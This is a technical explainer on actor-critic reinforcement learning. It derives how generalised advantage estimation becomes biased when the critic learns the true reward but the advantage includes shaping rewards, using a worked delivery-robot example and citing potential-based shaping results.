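# Policy-gradient bias when the critic learns the true reward and the advantage includes shaping rewards

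## How policy gradients, critics and shaping rewards fit together

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Actor-critic methods learn two functions. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Actor-critic methods use these estimates to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than usual, and update the actor accordingly.

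The reward that a designer cares about often arrives late or rarely, so designers add extra rewards during training, which is called reward shaping. The extra rewards can be included in the critic's training, the actor's updates, or both. If they are included only in the actor's updates, the actor and critic use different rewards, and the actor can settle on a policy that is optimal for neither reward.

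### States, returns and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The return from time t is the discounted sum r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, and three quantities describe what a policy π can expect of it:

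- the state value V^π(s), the expected return from state s under π;
- the action value Q^π(s,a), the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and follows π afterwards;
- the advantage A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), which compares the action with the policy's average behaviour in that state.

The designer wants to maximise J_r, the expected discounted return from the starting state under the true reward r.

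The running example is a delivery robot that stands at a junction and turns left or right. Turning gives no reward. The only action in the left room is to deliver a parcel, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. In the right room, the same action gives a reward of 8. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, turning left has an action value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and turning right has 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If the robot turns each way with probability 0.5, the value at the junction is 8.1, so the advantages are +0.9 for left and −0.9 for right.

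### The policy gradient and the baseline

An actor is a policy π_θ with adjustable parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network, and training moves θ in the direction that raises J_r. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved the formula for that direction, the policy gradient theorem:

∇J_r = Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a ∇π_θ(a|s) Q^π(s,a)

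Here d^π(s) is the sum over times t of γ^t times the probability of being in state s at time t. The proof applies the product rule to V^π(s) = Σ_a π_θ(a|s) Q^π(s,a), which gives one term with ∇π_θ and another with the gradient of the next state's value. Expanding that gradient in the same way at each later state gives the sum over states. The result contains no derivative of d^π, so an algorithm can follow the true gradient without computing how a change of policy affects which states the agent visits.

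Since ∇π_θ equals π_θ times ∇log π_θ, the inner sum is the average of Q^π(s,a) times the score ∇log π_θ(a|s) over the actions the policy takes. An agent can therefore estimate the gradient from its own experience. Suppose the robot has one parameter θ and turns left with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The score is 1 − p for left and −p for right. At p = ½ the gradient is ½ × ½ × 9 − ½ × ½ × 7.2 = 0.45, which correctly favours left. But a single attempt contributes either +4.5 or −3.6, so the estimate is very noisy.

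Subtracting a baseline b(s) from the action value reduces the noise without changing the average:

E_a[b(s) ∇log π_θ(a|s)] = b(s) Σ_a π_θ(a|s) ∇π_θ(a|s)/π_θ(a|s)
= b(s) ∇ Σ_a π_θ(a|s)
= b(s) ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and subtracting a baseline of 8.1 doesn't change the robot's mean update. It does remove the variance, because the update is now 0.45 whichever way the robot turns. Most algorithms weight the score by an advantage to reduce variance in this way.

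The lemma requires only that the baseline not depend on the current action. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lets the baseline depend on any state or action sampled before the current action, and *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the corresponding result for each agent in a team. Potential-based shaping contains a function of the next state, which does not meet this condition because the current action helps determine the next state.

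### TD errors, n-step estimates and λ

In practice nobody knows V^π, so the critic supplies an estimate V. The simplest advantage estimate is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The term γV(s_{t+1}) stands in for all the rewards after the first step, a substitution known as bootstrapping. If V is exact, the average TD error equals the true advantage, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out in its account of how actor-critic methods grew out of simpler policy gradients. An n-step estimate waits longer before it bootstraps:

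δ_t + γδ_{t+1} + … + γ^(n−1)δ_{t+n−1} = r_t + … + γ^(n−1)r_{t+n−1} + γ^n V(s_{t+n}) − V(s_t)

The critic's intermediate values cancel. What remains is n real rewards, one bootstrapped value with the weight γ^n, and the baseline V(s_t).

Schulman and colleagues averaged the n-step estimates for every n, with weights (1 − λ)λ^(n−1). The average simplifies to generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

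Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 0 this is the one-step TD error. At λ = 1 it is the full return minus V(s_t), so the critic acts only as a baseline and its errors cannot bias the gradient, but the estimate has higher variance because it includes the randomness of every later reward. Lower values of λ reduce the variance but allow the critic's errors to bias the gradient.

Suppose the robot's critic is correct except that it values the right room at 11 instead of 8. The TD error for turning right is 0.9 × 11 − 8.1 = 1.8, and the next one is 8 − 11 = −3, so GAE gives 1.8 − 2.7λ. At λ = 1 this is the correct −0.9. For any λ below one third, the estimate exceeds the +0.9 for turning left, and the actor learns to turn the wrong way. More data would not help if the critic stayed the same. Schulman and colleagues note that variance increases the number of samples needed, but bias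 can lead an algorithm to a policy that is not even a local optimum, however many samples it has.

*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) treats critic error the same way for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. In that analysis, the critic's error controls the bias in the actor's update, and the critic must track correct values that change whenever the actor does. Some current systems avoid bootstrapping. *T1* (2026), a language-model agent for long command-line tasks, trains with γ = λ = 1 and places the reward on the final token.

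Schulman and colleagues regard the undiscounted total reward as the real objective and the discount γ as another way to reduce variance, though discounting also introduces bias. J_r includes γ in the objective, so that source of bias does not arise.

### Shaping and the 1999 invariance theorem

A shaping term F is any reward, bonus or penalty that training adds to r. A badly chosen term changes which behaviour is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at a goal to its right. If the designer adds 3 points for each move to the right, a move right earns 2 points and a move left loses 1, so the pair gains 1 point. Without discounting, the bicycle earns more by repeating the pair forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded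 a learner for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

Potential-based shaping removes this loophole. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), for instance a rough measure of progress, and rewards changes in it:

F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle problem, with a potential that rises by 3 per step towards the goal, a move back now loses the 3 points that the move forward earned. The round trip totals −2, as it did without shaping.

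Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general: if F has the potential-based form, a policy is optimal for r + F exactly when it is optimal for r. The proof is short. The optimal action values satisfy the Bellman equation

Q*(s,a) = E[r + γ max_{a′} Q*(s′,a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

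Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_{a′} (Q*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the reward r + F, and its solution is Q* − Φ. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. For any fixed policy, action values and state values also both fall by Φ(s), so the advantages don't change.

The theorem assumes a finite set of states and actions, a potential that depends on the state alone, and the same γ in F as in the return. If γ = 1, every policy must also be certain to reach a final state, and the convention is to set the potential there to zero. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may change the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the decision process. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthened the conditions under which potential-based shaping is the only safe addition.

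The proof compares the optimal policies of two decision problems and does not involve an actor, critic or update rule. The guarantee applies to an algorithm that maximises the expected return under r + F, but not to one whose updates follow some other direction, even if F has the right form.

*PROMPTMINER* (2025), which uses PPO to reconstruct the prompts behind generated images, discusses implementations that add potential-based shaping to the reward but leave the critic unshifted. It acknowledges that the gradients are then not exactly equivalent, but argues that the invariance theorem still preserves the optimal policy. That is right if the critic then learns the shaped reward, or if the advantage uses full returns. The theorem does not support the conclusion if the critic keeps learning r and the advantage bootstraps, because the actor's updates no longer follow the gradient of the shaped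 objective.

### Which reward reaches the critic and which the actor

An arrangement is a choice of which reward to train the critic on and which reward to use in the advantage. In the table, V_r is the critic for the true reward and V_{r+F} the critic for the shaped reward.

| Critic learns | Advantage uses | One-step advantage | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | r | r + γV_r(s′) − V_r(s) | Ordinary actor-critic; no shaping |
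| r | r + F | r + F + γV_r(s′) − V_r(s) | True-reward critic with a shaped advantage: **the arrangement studied here** |
| r + F | r | r + γV_{r+F}(s′) − V_{r+F}(s) | Shaped-reward critic with an unshaped advantage |
| r + F | r + F | r + F + γV_{r+F}(s′) − V_{r+F}(s) | Ordinary actor-critic on the shaped reward |

When the critic and advantage use the same reward, the standard theory applies to that reward. Most shaping works this way. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) add a bonus for actions common in the agent's best past episodes, compute GAE from the enlarged reward and use the result to update both actor and critic. They note that the 1999 theorem does not cover their bonus because it is not potential-based, but their critic and advantage still use the same reward.

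When the critic learns the true reward r but the advantage includes the shaping reward F, even a critic that is exact for r can be wrong for r + F. The bootstrapped part of the advantage then leaves out future shaping rewards. The reverse mismatch, a shaped-reward critic with a true-reward advantage, errs in the other direction. For potential-based shaping, an exact shaped-reward critic equals V_r − Φ. Substituting this into the table's third row gives, on average, the true advantage minus the expected F, which would discourage the actions that the shaping was meant to encourage.

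A true-reward critic can still be a reasonable choice for teams. Cooperative agents often share a critic that takes the whole situation as input and estimates the team's reward, but each agent also needs a signal about its own contribution. In *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) train the shared critic on a team reward learned from preferences between trajectories. They compute each agent's advantage by adding a local reward to the rescaled change in the shared critic's value. The weighted sum of the local rewards equals the team reward up to a constant, so they are not independent bonuses. In simulated ten-against-ten StarCraft battles, this version's win rate was about two percentage points higher than that of a version with a shared advantage, but the difference was no larger than the spread between training runs.

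The other reason is to make the value estimate reflect the real goal. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that exploration bonuses bias value functions with respect to the main task. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) adds that these bonuses shrink as the agent gains experience, so the critic's target keeps changing, and that past bonuses persist in the value estimate. Training the critic without the bonus avoids these problems.

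Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026) had a related motive in *MIRA*. Early in training, when reward is sparse, a critic gives nearly the same value to everything, so the advantages carry little information. They therefore add a bonus directly to the advantage when the agent's steps resemble stored successful behaviour or a language model's suggestions, without changing the reward or the critic. They shrink the bonus to zero over time so that the final policy is optimized for the true reward.

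A method can train a critic on the true reward and still avoid the mismatch by adding a second critic that accounts for the added rewards. *Adventurer* (2025) fits one advantage function to the task reward and another to the exploration bonus, then trains the actor on their weighted sum. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes LIIR, a multi-agent method in which one critic learns the task reward and a proxy critic learns the sum of the task and individual rewards. Each agent updates its policy using the proxy critic.

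Suppose the right room in the robot example has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of zero. Turning right then earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and leaving the right room one step later gives a shaping reward of −5. A shaped-reward critic values the right room at 8 − 5 = 3, so the one-step advantage of turning right is 4.5 + 0.9 × 3 − 8.1 = −0.9, the correct value. A true-reward critic still values the room at 8, so the advantage becomes 4.5 + 0.9 × 8 − 8.1 = 3.6. The advantage of turning left is only 0.9, so the actor learns to fetch the smaller reward.

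## What the actor's average update contains when the critic ignores shaping

The robot's actor went wrong with a one-step advantage. Most actor-critic algorithms use GAE with a larger λ, which credits earlier actions with some of the later shaping. The size and direction of the error then depend on λ, when the shaping arrives, and where in the calculation the designer adds it.

### The expected advantage is A_r + B_λ

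Assume that the critic equals V_r, the exact value of the current policy under the true reward. If the designer adds F to the reward before computing the TD errors, each TD error becomes δ_t + F_t, where δ_t is the TD error for r alone. GAE then splits into two sums:

Â_t = Σ_{l≥0} (γλ)^l δ_{t+l} + Σ_{l≥0} (γλ)^l F_{t+l}

We average each sum over everything that can follow action a in state s. The first term of the first sum, δ_t, averages to the true advantage A_r(s,a) because the critic is exact.

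Every later TD error δ averages to zero. For each action in a later state, δ averages to that action's advantage, and these advantages average to zero under the policy because V_r is the policy-weighted average of Q_r. The first sum therefore contributes A_r(s,a) for any λ.

Nothing cancels in the second sum, because the critic holds no forecast of F. Its average is the shaping contribution:

B_λ(s,a) = E_π[Σ_{l≥0} (γλ)^l F_{t+l} | s_t = s, a_t = a]

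The expected advantage is therefore

E[Â_t | s_t = s, a_t = a] = A_r(s,a) + B_λ(s,a)

The actor's average update discounts a true reward l steps ahead by γ^l, but a shaping term at the same step by (γλ)^l. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a true reward 20 steps ahead keeps 82% of its value and a shaping term keeps 29%. At 50 steps, they keep 61% and 5%.

An analysis by Schulman and colleagues helps explain why only the shaping loses weight. They treat the TD error as a shaped reward, with the critic V as the potential, and GAE as the sum of these rewards at the steeper discount γλ. Their response function measures how much an action changes the expected reward l steps later. If V is exact, the response of the TD errors is zero after the first step, so the steeper discount removes noise but no signal. The response of the shaping reward F is still spread over time, so the steeper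 discount removes part of it.

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot replaces the potential with a bonus of 3 for delivering in the right-hand room. Under r + F, turning right is worth 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, against 9 for left. At the junction, B_λ is 0.9λ × 3 = 2.7λ for right and zero for left. If the robot turns each way half the time, the expected advantages are −0.9 + 2.7λ for right and +0.9 for left. The actor learns to turn right only if λ is above two thirds.

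If the designer instead gives a bonus of 2.7 when the robot turns right, the discounted value of the bonus is the same, but B_λ is 2.7 for every λ. The actor then turns right even at λ = 0. So two shaping schemes with the same expected return can train different policies, and at low λ a bonus has more effect if it comes sooner.

Pham and colleagues proved a closely related identity for their bonus. With the critic held fixed, the shaped advantage on any stretch of experience equals the unshaped advantage plus the sum of later bonuses, weighted by powers of γλ. Their version requires neither averaging nor an exact critic. In their algorithm, however, it describes only a single GAE computation, because training then moves the critic towards the shaped reward. They also show that if no state's value changes by more than ε, the advantage changes by at most (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γλ). A true-reward critic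 changes as the policy changes, but it never learns to predict F, so the effect that is momentary in their algorithm is permanent here.

Real critics are not exact, so write the learned critic as V_r + e, where e(s) is its error in state s. Each TD error then gains γe(s_{t+1}) − e(s_t), which is a potential-based shaping term with e as its potential, so the effects of critic error and shaping add together in the advantage. For the robot's critic that overvalued the right room, e is 3 there and zero elsewhere. Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues (2009), in *Natural actor–critic algorithms*, derived the gradient bias that a linear critic causes, without any shaping, for agents that maximise average reward per step. The derivations below assume an exact critic so that all of the bias comes from F.

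### How λ changes the update

At λ = 0, B_λ reduces to F̄(s,a), the expected shaping term for the current step. The actor's update then accounts for future true rewards but only the current step's shaping reward. A bonus for reaching a subgoal reinforces the last action before the subgoal but none of the earlier actions that brought the agent close to it. Designers often add such bonuses to guide an agent through a long sequence of actions, but the bonuses can't do this at λ = 0 if the critic ignores shaping.

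At λ = 1, B_1(s,a) is the full discounted return of the shaping terms, which is the action value Q_F(s,a) under F alone. The expected advantage becomes

A_r(s,a) + Q_F(s,a) = Q_{r+F}(s,a) − V_r(s)

The critic's value V_r(s) depends only on the state, so it is a baseline, and the actor follows the gradient of J_{r+F}. Training the critic on the true reward affects the variance of the update but not its average, so it gives no protection against a badly chosen shaping term. With the bonus of 3, the robot learns to prefer the delivery worth 8 to the one worth 10, even though its critic correctly estimates the true value of that policy.

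This result requires rollouts that continue to the end of the episode. PPO usually collects experience in fixed-length segments and uses the critic's value at the cut in place of all later rewards. An exact V_r matches the later true rewards on average but omits the later shaping terms. At λ = 1, an action taken k steps before the cut therefore receives credit for only k shaping terms. The same action in the same state can receive different shaping credit depending on its position in the segment.

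For λ below 1, the actor's average update is in general not the gradient of any objective. A small extension of the robot example proves this. Let the robot turn right with probability u, which depends on a parameter θ. In the right room, let it photograph the parcel with probability q, which depends on a separate parameter φ, and let the photograph earn a bonus f. Write u′ and q′ for the derivatives of the two probabilities. Shaping adds these amounts to the two components of the update:

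θ component: γλ u′ q f
φ component: γ u q′ f

If the two components formed the gradient of some function, the derivative of the first with respect to φ would equal the derivative of the second with respect to θ. These are γλu′q′f and γu′q′f, which are equal only if λ = 1 or both are zero. The true-reward part of the update is a gradient, so the full update has the same asymmetry as the shaping part.

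This happens because the update weights states by γ per step but discounts the shaping rewards that follow them by γλ per step. Nota (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, studied the same kind of mismatch in ordinary training. Many implementations discount the rewards after each action but omit the factor γ^t that the policy gradient theorem places on later states. Nota proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function, and gave an example where exact updates drive the policy towards the worst possible one. If γ = 1, the shaping part of the actor's update is exactly the update Nota analysed, with λ in place of the discount factor.

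In code that omits γ^t, A_r + B_λ is still the correct expected advantage for each state and action. But by Nota's result, the actor does not follow the gradient of J_r, even when F is zero.

### Adding the term before or after GAE

A designer can also compute GAE from the true reward r and add the shaping term to the finished advantage. The term then affects only the action at its own time step, and the expected advantage is A_r(s,a) + F̄(s,a) for every λ. This is the same expected advantage as in the λ = 0 case, but the designer can still choose any λ for the true reward.

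Pham and colleagues point out that a bonus added before GAE at time τ also appears in the advantage of every earlier step t in the same segment, with weight (γλ)^(τ−t). On a long segment, the weights add up to nearly 1/(1 − γλ), or about 17 when γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. A coefficient that suits one placement, before or after GAE, may therefore be far too large or too small for the other. Pham and colleagues place their bonus before GAE because it gives credit to earlier steps, and their controlled tests on delayed decisions support that choice.

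Where a shaping term is added can also determine whether it has any effect. Suppose F depends only on the current state, such as a bonus for each step that the agent spends in a certain room. If F is added to the finished advantage, it acts as a baseline and doesn't change the average update. If it is added before GAE with λ above zero, it gives credit to earlier actions that led to the room. The robot's bonus of 3 is such a term, because the right room has only one action. Adding the bonus after GAE raises the advantage of an action that the robot takes anyway, so the choice at the junction never changes. Adding it before GAE reverses that choice once λ exceeds two thirds.

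In the method of Nourzad and Joe-Wong, the final advantage is ηA + ξU, where A is the critic's advantage and U is a bonus for matching stored behaviour. They require ξ to be smaller than η throughout training, and they move η towards 1 as ξ shrinks. They also prove that when the critic's advantages are close to zero, the update is at least ξ times the size of the update from U alone, apart from a small error. This can happen at any stage of training, and when it does, U largely determines the direction in which the policy moves. The final policy therefore depends on whether ξ reaches zero.

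*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026) applies the idea to model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to plan its next movements. The policy adjusts the weights in that problem. One of the paper's methods adds βΔ to the finished PPO advantage. Δ is positive when the policy's mean output has moved from a reference setting in a direction that is favourable according to the solver's gradient. Because Δ is calculated from the mean output, not the sampled action, the baseline lemma implies that βΔ can change the average update only if the reference setting or the solver's gradient depends on the sampled action.

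### The bias and the exact condition for it to vanish

The bias is the difference between the actor's expected update and the gradient of J_r. The A_r part of the advantage reproduces that gradient, so the bias is the average of the score times B_λ:

bias = Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a π_θ(a|s) B_λ(s,a) ∇log π_θ(a|s)

Adding any function of the state to B_λ leaves the bias unchanged, so the bias depends only on how B_λ differs between actions in the same state.

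The bias has one component for each policy parameter θ_i. Write ψ_i(s,a) for the matching component of the score, ∂log π_θ(a|s)/∂θ_i. The bias is zero exactly when, for every i,

Σ_s Σ_a d^π(s) π_θ(a|s) B_λ(s,a) ψ_i(s,a) = 0

Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, treat a weighted sum of this kind as an inner product between two functions of state and action. They minimise average cost and weight states by their long-run frequencies, but the algebra is the same with the discounted weights d^π. In their terms, the expected update for a parameter is correct only if B_λ is orthogonal to that parameter's component of the score under the policy's distribution of states and actions.

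Konda and Tsitsiklis used the inner product to show that a critic needs to learn only the projection of Q onto the space spanned by the score components, because the gradient depends on Q only through that projection. This space has at most as many dimensions as the policy has parameters. Shaping likewise affects the average update only through the projection of B_λ onto this space. In a problem with a million state-action pairs and a policy with a thousand parameters, B_λ can therefore vary in at least 999,000 independent directions without changing the average update.

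So B_λ can depend on the action and still cause no bias. Suppose the robot works at two junctions and uses one parameter for both, turning left with the same probability p at each. Shaping adds +1 for turning left at the first junction, −1 for turning left at the second, and nothing for turning right. If the two junctions have equal weight in d^π, the contributions to the update are ½p(1 − p) and −½p(1 − p), which cancel. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, a bias of 0.4p(1 − p) remains. With a separate parameter for each junction, both parameters receive a biased update whatever the weights. The cancellation depends on how often the policy visits each state, which changes during training. Shaping therefore has no effect over a whole training run only if the condition holds for every policy the run produces.

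### Compatible function approximation

Sutton and colleagues had used the same orthogonality to justify replacing the true action values Q with a learned approximation f_w(s,a), which has adjustable weights w. The approximation is compatible with the policy if its gradient with respect to w equals the score. Fitting a compatible f_w to Q by least squares makes the error, Q − f_w, orthogonal to every component of the score. An actor that uses f_w in place of Q therefore follows the exact gradient, even if the approximation is poor in other respects.

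The shaped advantage A_r + B_λ also approximates A_r, with error B_λ, and gives the correct gradient under the same condition. Least-squares fitting ensures that f_w meets this condition, but B_λ need not meet it, because designers choose F without reference to the policy's parameters.

A natural gradient doesn't remove the bias. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix G, the average product of the score ψ with itself, so that steps depend less on how the designer parameterised the policy. Bhatnagar and colleagues show that the best weights for a compatible approximation are w* = G⁻¹E[Qψ], which is also the natural gradient of the objective. Replacing Q with A_r + B_λ adds the term G⁻¹E[B_λψ], whose entries are the coefficients from a linear regression of B_λ on the score components. Since G is invertible, these coefficients are all zero only if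 the ordinary bias, E[B_λψ], is zero.

### Tabular softmax policies

Accidental cancellation requires states or actions to share parameters. A tabular softmax policy shares none: it has a separate parameter θ_{s,a} for each state and action, and π_θ(a|s) is proportional to exp(θ_{s,a}). *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the gradient for this policy. With d^π as defined here, it is

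∂J_r/∂θ_{s,a} = d^π(s) π_θ(a|s) A_r(s,a)

The derivation uses the fact that the score for θ_{s,a} is zero in every other state. Within state s, it equals 1 − π_θ(a|s) if the agent takes a and −π_θ(a|s) if it takes another action. Putting the same score into the bias formula gives

bias_{s,a} = d^π(s) π_θ(a|s) [B_λ(s,a) − Σ_{a′} π_θ(a′|s) B_λ(s,a′)]

A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability, so in a state that the agent visits, the bias is zero for all actions only if each B_λ(s,a) equals the policy's average B_λ in that state. In visited states, B_λ must therefore depend only on the state and not on the action. In a state that the agent never visits, d^π(s) is zero, so B_λ can take any values.

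That exception may not arise. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), which uses the same gradient formula to study how fast exact gradient ascent approaches the optimal policy, assumes that episodes can start in every state. Every state then has positive weight, and B_λ must be independent of the action everywhere. Neural network policies share parameters between states, so they fall between the tabular case and the two-junction example. The more freely a network can adjust its action probabilities in each state, the less cancellation is possible.

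For potential-based shaping, B_λ has a simple closed form, and whether it depends on the action turns on λ.

### When the bias helps

A biased update can still improve the true return. Pham and colleagues compared two small updates to the same policy, one with an extra score f(s,a) and one without. Each update multiplies the action probabilities by an exponential of the score and normalises them. To first order in the step size, the difference in true return is proportional to the average of f(s,a)A_r(s,a) over the policy's states and actions. For shaping added before GAE, f is the propagated contribution B_λ. Shaping therefore speeds up learning of the true task if B_λ tends to be high for actions with a positive true advantage, and slows it down if B_λ tends to be high for actions with a negative one.

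In the robot example with a bonus of 3 and equal turning probabilities, the average is ½ × 2.7λ × (−0.9) = −1.215λ. Shaping therefore hurts at every λ above zero. Even below two thirds, where the robot still learns to turn left, it learns more slowly. The comparison covers one small step from a given policy. It doesn't determine where training ends, because an update that helps at first can keep changing the policy after the change stops helping.

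### The update for each λ and placement

The table assumes an exact true-reward critic and state weights that include γ^t.

| Where the designer adds F | λ | Expected advantage | Actor's average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GAE | 0 | A_r + F̄ | ∇J_r plus a bias from immediate shaping |
| Before GAE | Between 0 and 1 | A_r + B_λ | ∇J_r plus a bias from shaping discounted at γλ; in general not the gradient of any objective |
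| Before GAE, full episodes | 1 | Q_{r+F} − V_r | ∇J_{r+F} |
| Before GAE, segments cut short | 1 | A_r plus shaping up to the cut, discounted at γ | ∇J_r plus a bias that depends on each action's distance from the cut |
| To the finished advantage | Any | A_r + F̄ | The same as adding F before GAE at λ = 0 |

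## Potential-based shaping: when it cancels and when it does not

Under potential-based shaping, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses it on leaving. Whether the two amounts cancel in the actor's update depends on λ and on which reward the critic learned.

### Full returns leave only a baseline

Suppose an episode ends at time T. The discounted shaping terms from time t onwards add up to

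Σ_{l=0}^{T−t−1} γ^l [γΦ(s_{t+l+1}) − Φ(s_{t+l})] = γ^{T−t}Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_t)

The potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both with the same discount, so it cancels. The term for the final state vanishes if terminal states have zero potential. It also vanishes if the task never ends, as long as Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. Only −Φ(s_t) remains, and the current action cannot affect it.

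At λ = 1 the shaping contribution is therefore B_1(s,a) = −Φ(s), which is a pure baseline, so the bias is zero for every policy and parameterisation. This holds whichever reward the critic has learned, because the critic does not appear in the sum.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the common claim that a loop of states earns no shaping reward. Individual steps around the loop can earn positive amounts. The shaping rewards cancel only in the discounted total, which is the same for every policy from a given starting state.

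Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, proved the matching result for policy gradients. In Property 1, they show that potential-based shaping leaves the expected update unchanged and can increase its variance. They analyse the update without γ^t, which most code also omits, but the proof uses only the telescoping sum and the baseline lemma, so it also works with γ^t included. They consider the result a limitation of potential-based shaping, since the shaping cannot steer the expected update, and they propose learning how to combine the rewards instead.

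For the second part, they consider an episode with a single step and no critic. Shaping then changes the variance of the update by

E[ψ²(Φ² − 2Φr)]

where ψ is the score and Φ is the potential of the starting state. Suppose the robot chooses with equal probability between rewards of 10 and 8, and the score is ½ for one action and −½ for the other. The variance is (9 − Φ)²/4. A potential of 9 removes it entirely, because 9 is the average reward. Any potential above 18 makes the variance larger than it was without shaping. An over-optimistic potential can therefore slow learning even though it introduces no bias.

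Shaping can increase variance when the critic learns the true reward, because V_r is already a good baseline and shaping moves the baseline away from it. At the robot's first junction, the update was 0.45 whichever way the robot turned. If the junction has a potential of 5, the update at λ = 1 becomes −2.05 for a left turn and 2.95 for a right turn. The average is still 0.45, but the variance rises from 0 to 6.25. *PROMPTMINER* suggests that a potential correlated with returns reduces variance early in training, when the critic is inaccurate. That is plausible, but the benefit disappears as the critic learns V_r.

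### A shaped-reward critic absorbs the potential

A critic trained on r + F learns V_r − Φ. Its TD error on the shaped reward is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V_r(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V_r(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV_r(s′) − V_r(s)

The potentials cancel within each step, so GAE gives the same advantage as it would without shaping, on every trajectory and for every λ. V_r need not be exact, because any critic V gives the same TD errors on r as V − Φ gives on r + F. *PROMPTMINER* proves this for PPO and adds that the critic's squared loss is also unchanged if the targets and predictions both shift by −Φ.

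Once the critic has shifted, shaping has no effect on the actor, not even on the variance of its updates. Any benefit must come earlier, while the critic is still learning the shift. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives a precise version of this result for Q-learning, which learns action values and has no separate actor. It compares a learner that receives potential-based shaping with one that receives none but starts with action values higher by Φ(s). Given the same experience, both learners' action values change by the same amount at every update.

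The proof is by induction. At the start neither table has changed. If the changes have been equal so far, the second learner's values exceed the first's by Φ in every state. Its bootstrapped target is then higher by γΦ(s′) and its current estimate by Φ(s). The difference, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), is the shaping term that the first learner receives, so both learners make the same update. They also behave alike if their choices depend only on differences between action values, as in greedy, ε-greedy and softmax selection. Wiewiora extends the result to other TD methods and to eligibility traces, which spread each update over earlier states.

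The same induction works for an actor-critic whose critic is a table of state values. If the shaped learner's critic starts at V_0, an unshaped learner whose critic starts at V_0 + Φ computes identical TD errors, so the two learners make the same updates to their critics and actors. When the critic learns r + F, potential-based shaping therefore has the same effect as adding Φ to the critic's initial values, an offset that training removes. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming this equivalence for neural networks, where one update changes the estimates for many states.

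A temporary error can still slow learning considerably. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave an agent on a 25-by-25 grid the best possible potential, the optimal value function. The agent had not converged after 100,000 steps when every action value was initialised at 1 or at −1. It converged quickly with an initial value of 0, and with 0.01 it also avoided a long period of unstable performance. The optimal policy was the same in all four cases.

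### A true-reward critic leaves a residual

A true-reward critic never learns the shift. Substituting F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) into the definition of the shaping contribution gives

B_λ(s,a) = E_π[Σ_{l≥0} (γλ)^l (γΦ(s_{t+l+1}) − Φ(s_{t+l})) | s_t = s, a_t = a]

The potential of the current state appears once, with coefficient −1. For k ≥ 1, the potential of the state k steps ahead appears twice. The agent gains it on arrival, with weight γ(γλ)^(k−1), and gives it back on departure, with weight (γλ)^k. The difference is γ(1−λ)(γλ)^(k−1), so

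B_λ(s,a) = −Φ(s) + γ(1−λ) Σ_{k≥1} (γλ)^(k−1) E[Φ(s_{t+k}) | s, a]

The first term is a baseline. The second depends on the action, because the action influences which states follow, and it disappears only at λ = 1 or when the weighted sum happens to be the same for every action. Otherwise the actor favours actions that lead to states of high potential. (With shared policy parameters, the effects in different states can also cancel, as in the earlier two-junction example.)

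This residual arises because shaping changes each TD error exactly as a critic error of Φ would, by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). On every trajectory, GAE on the shaped reward with a true-reward critic therefore gives the same advantages as GAE on the true reward with the wrong critic, V_r + Φ. Training never removes this error if the critic learns r alone.

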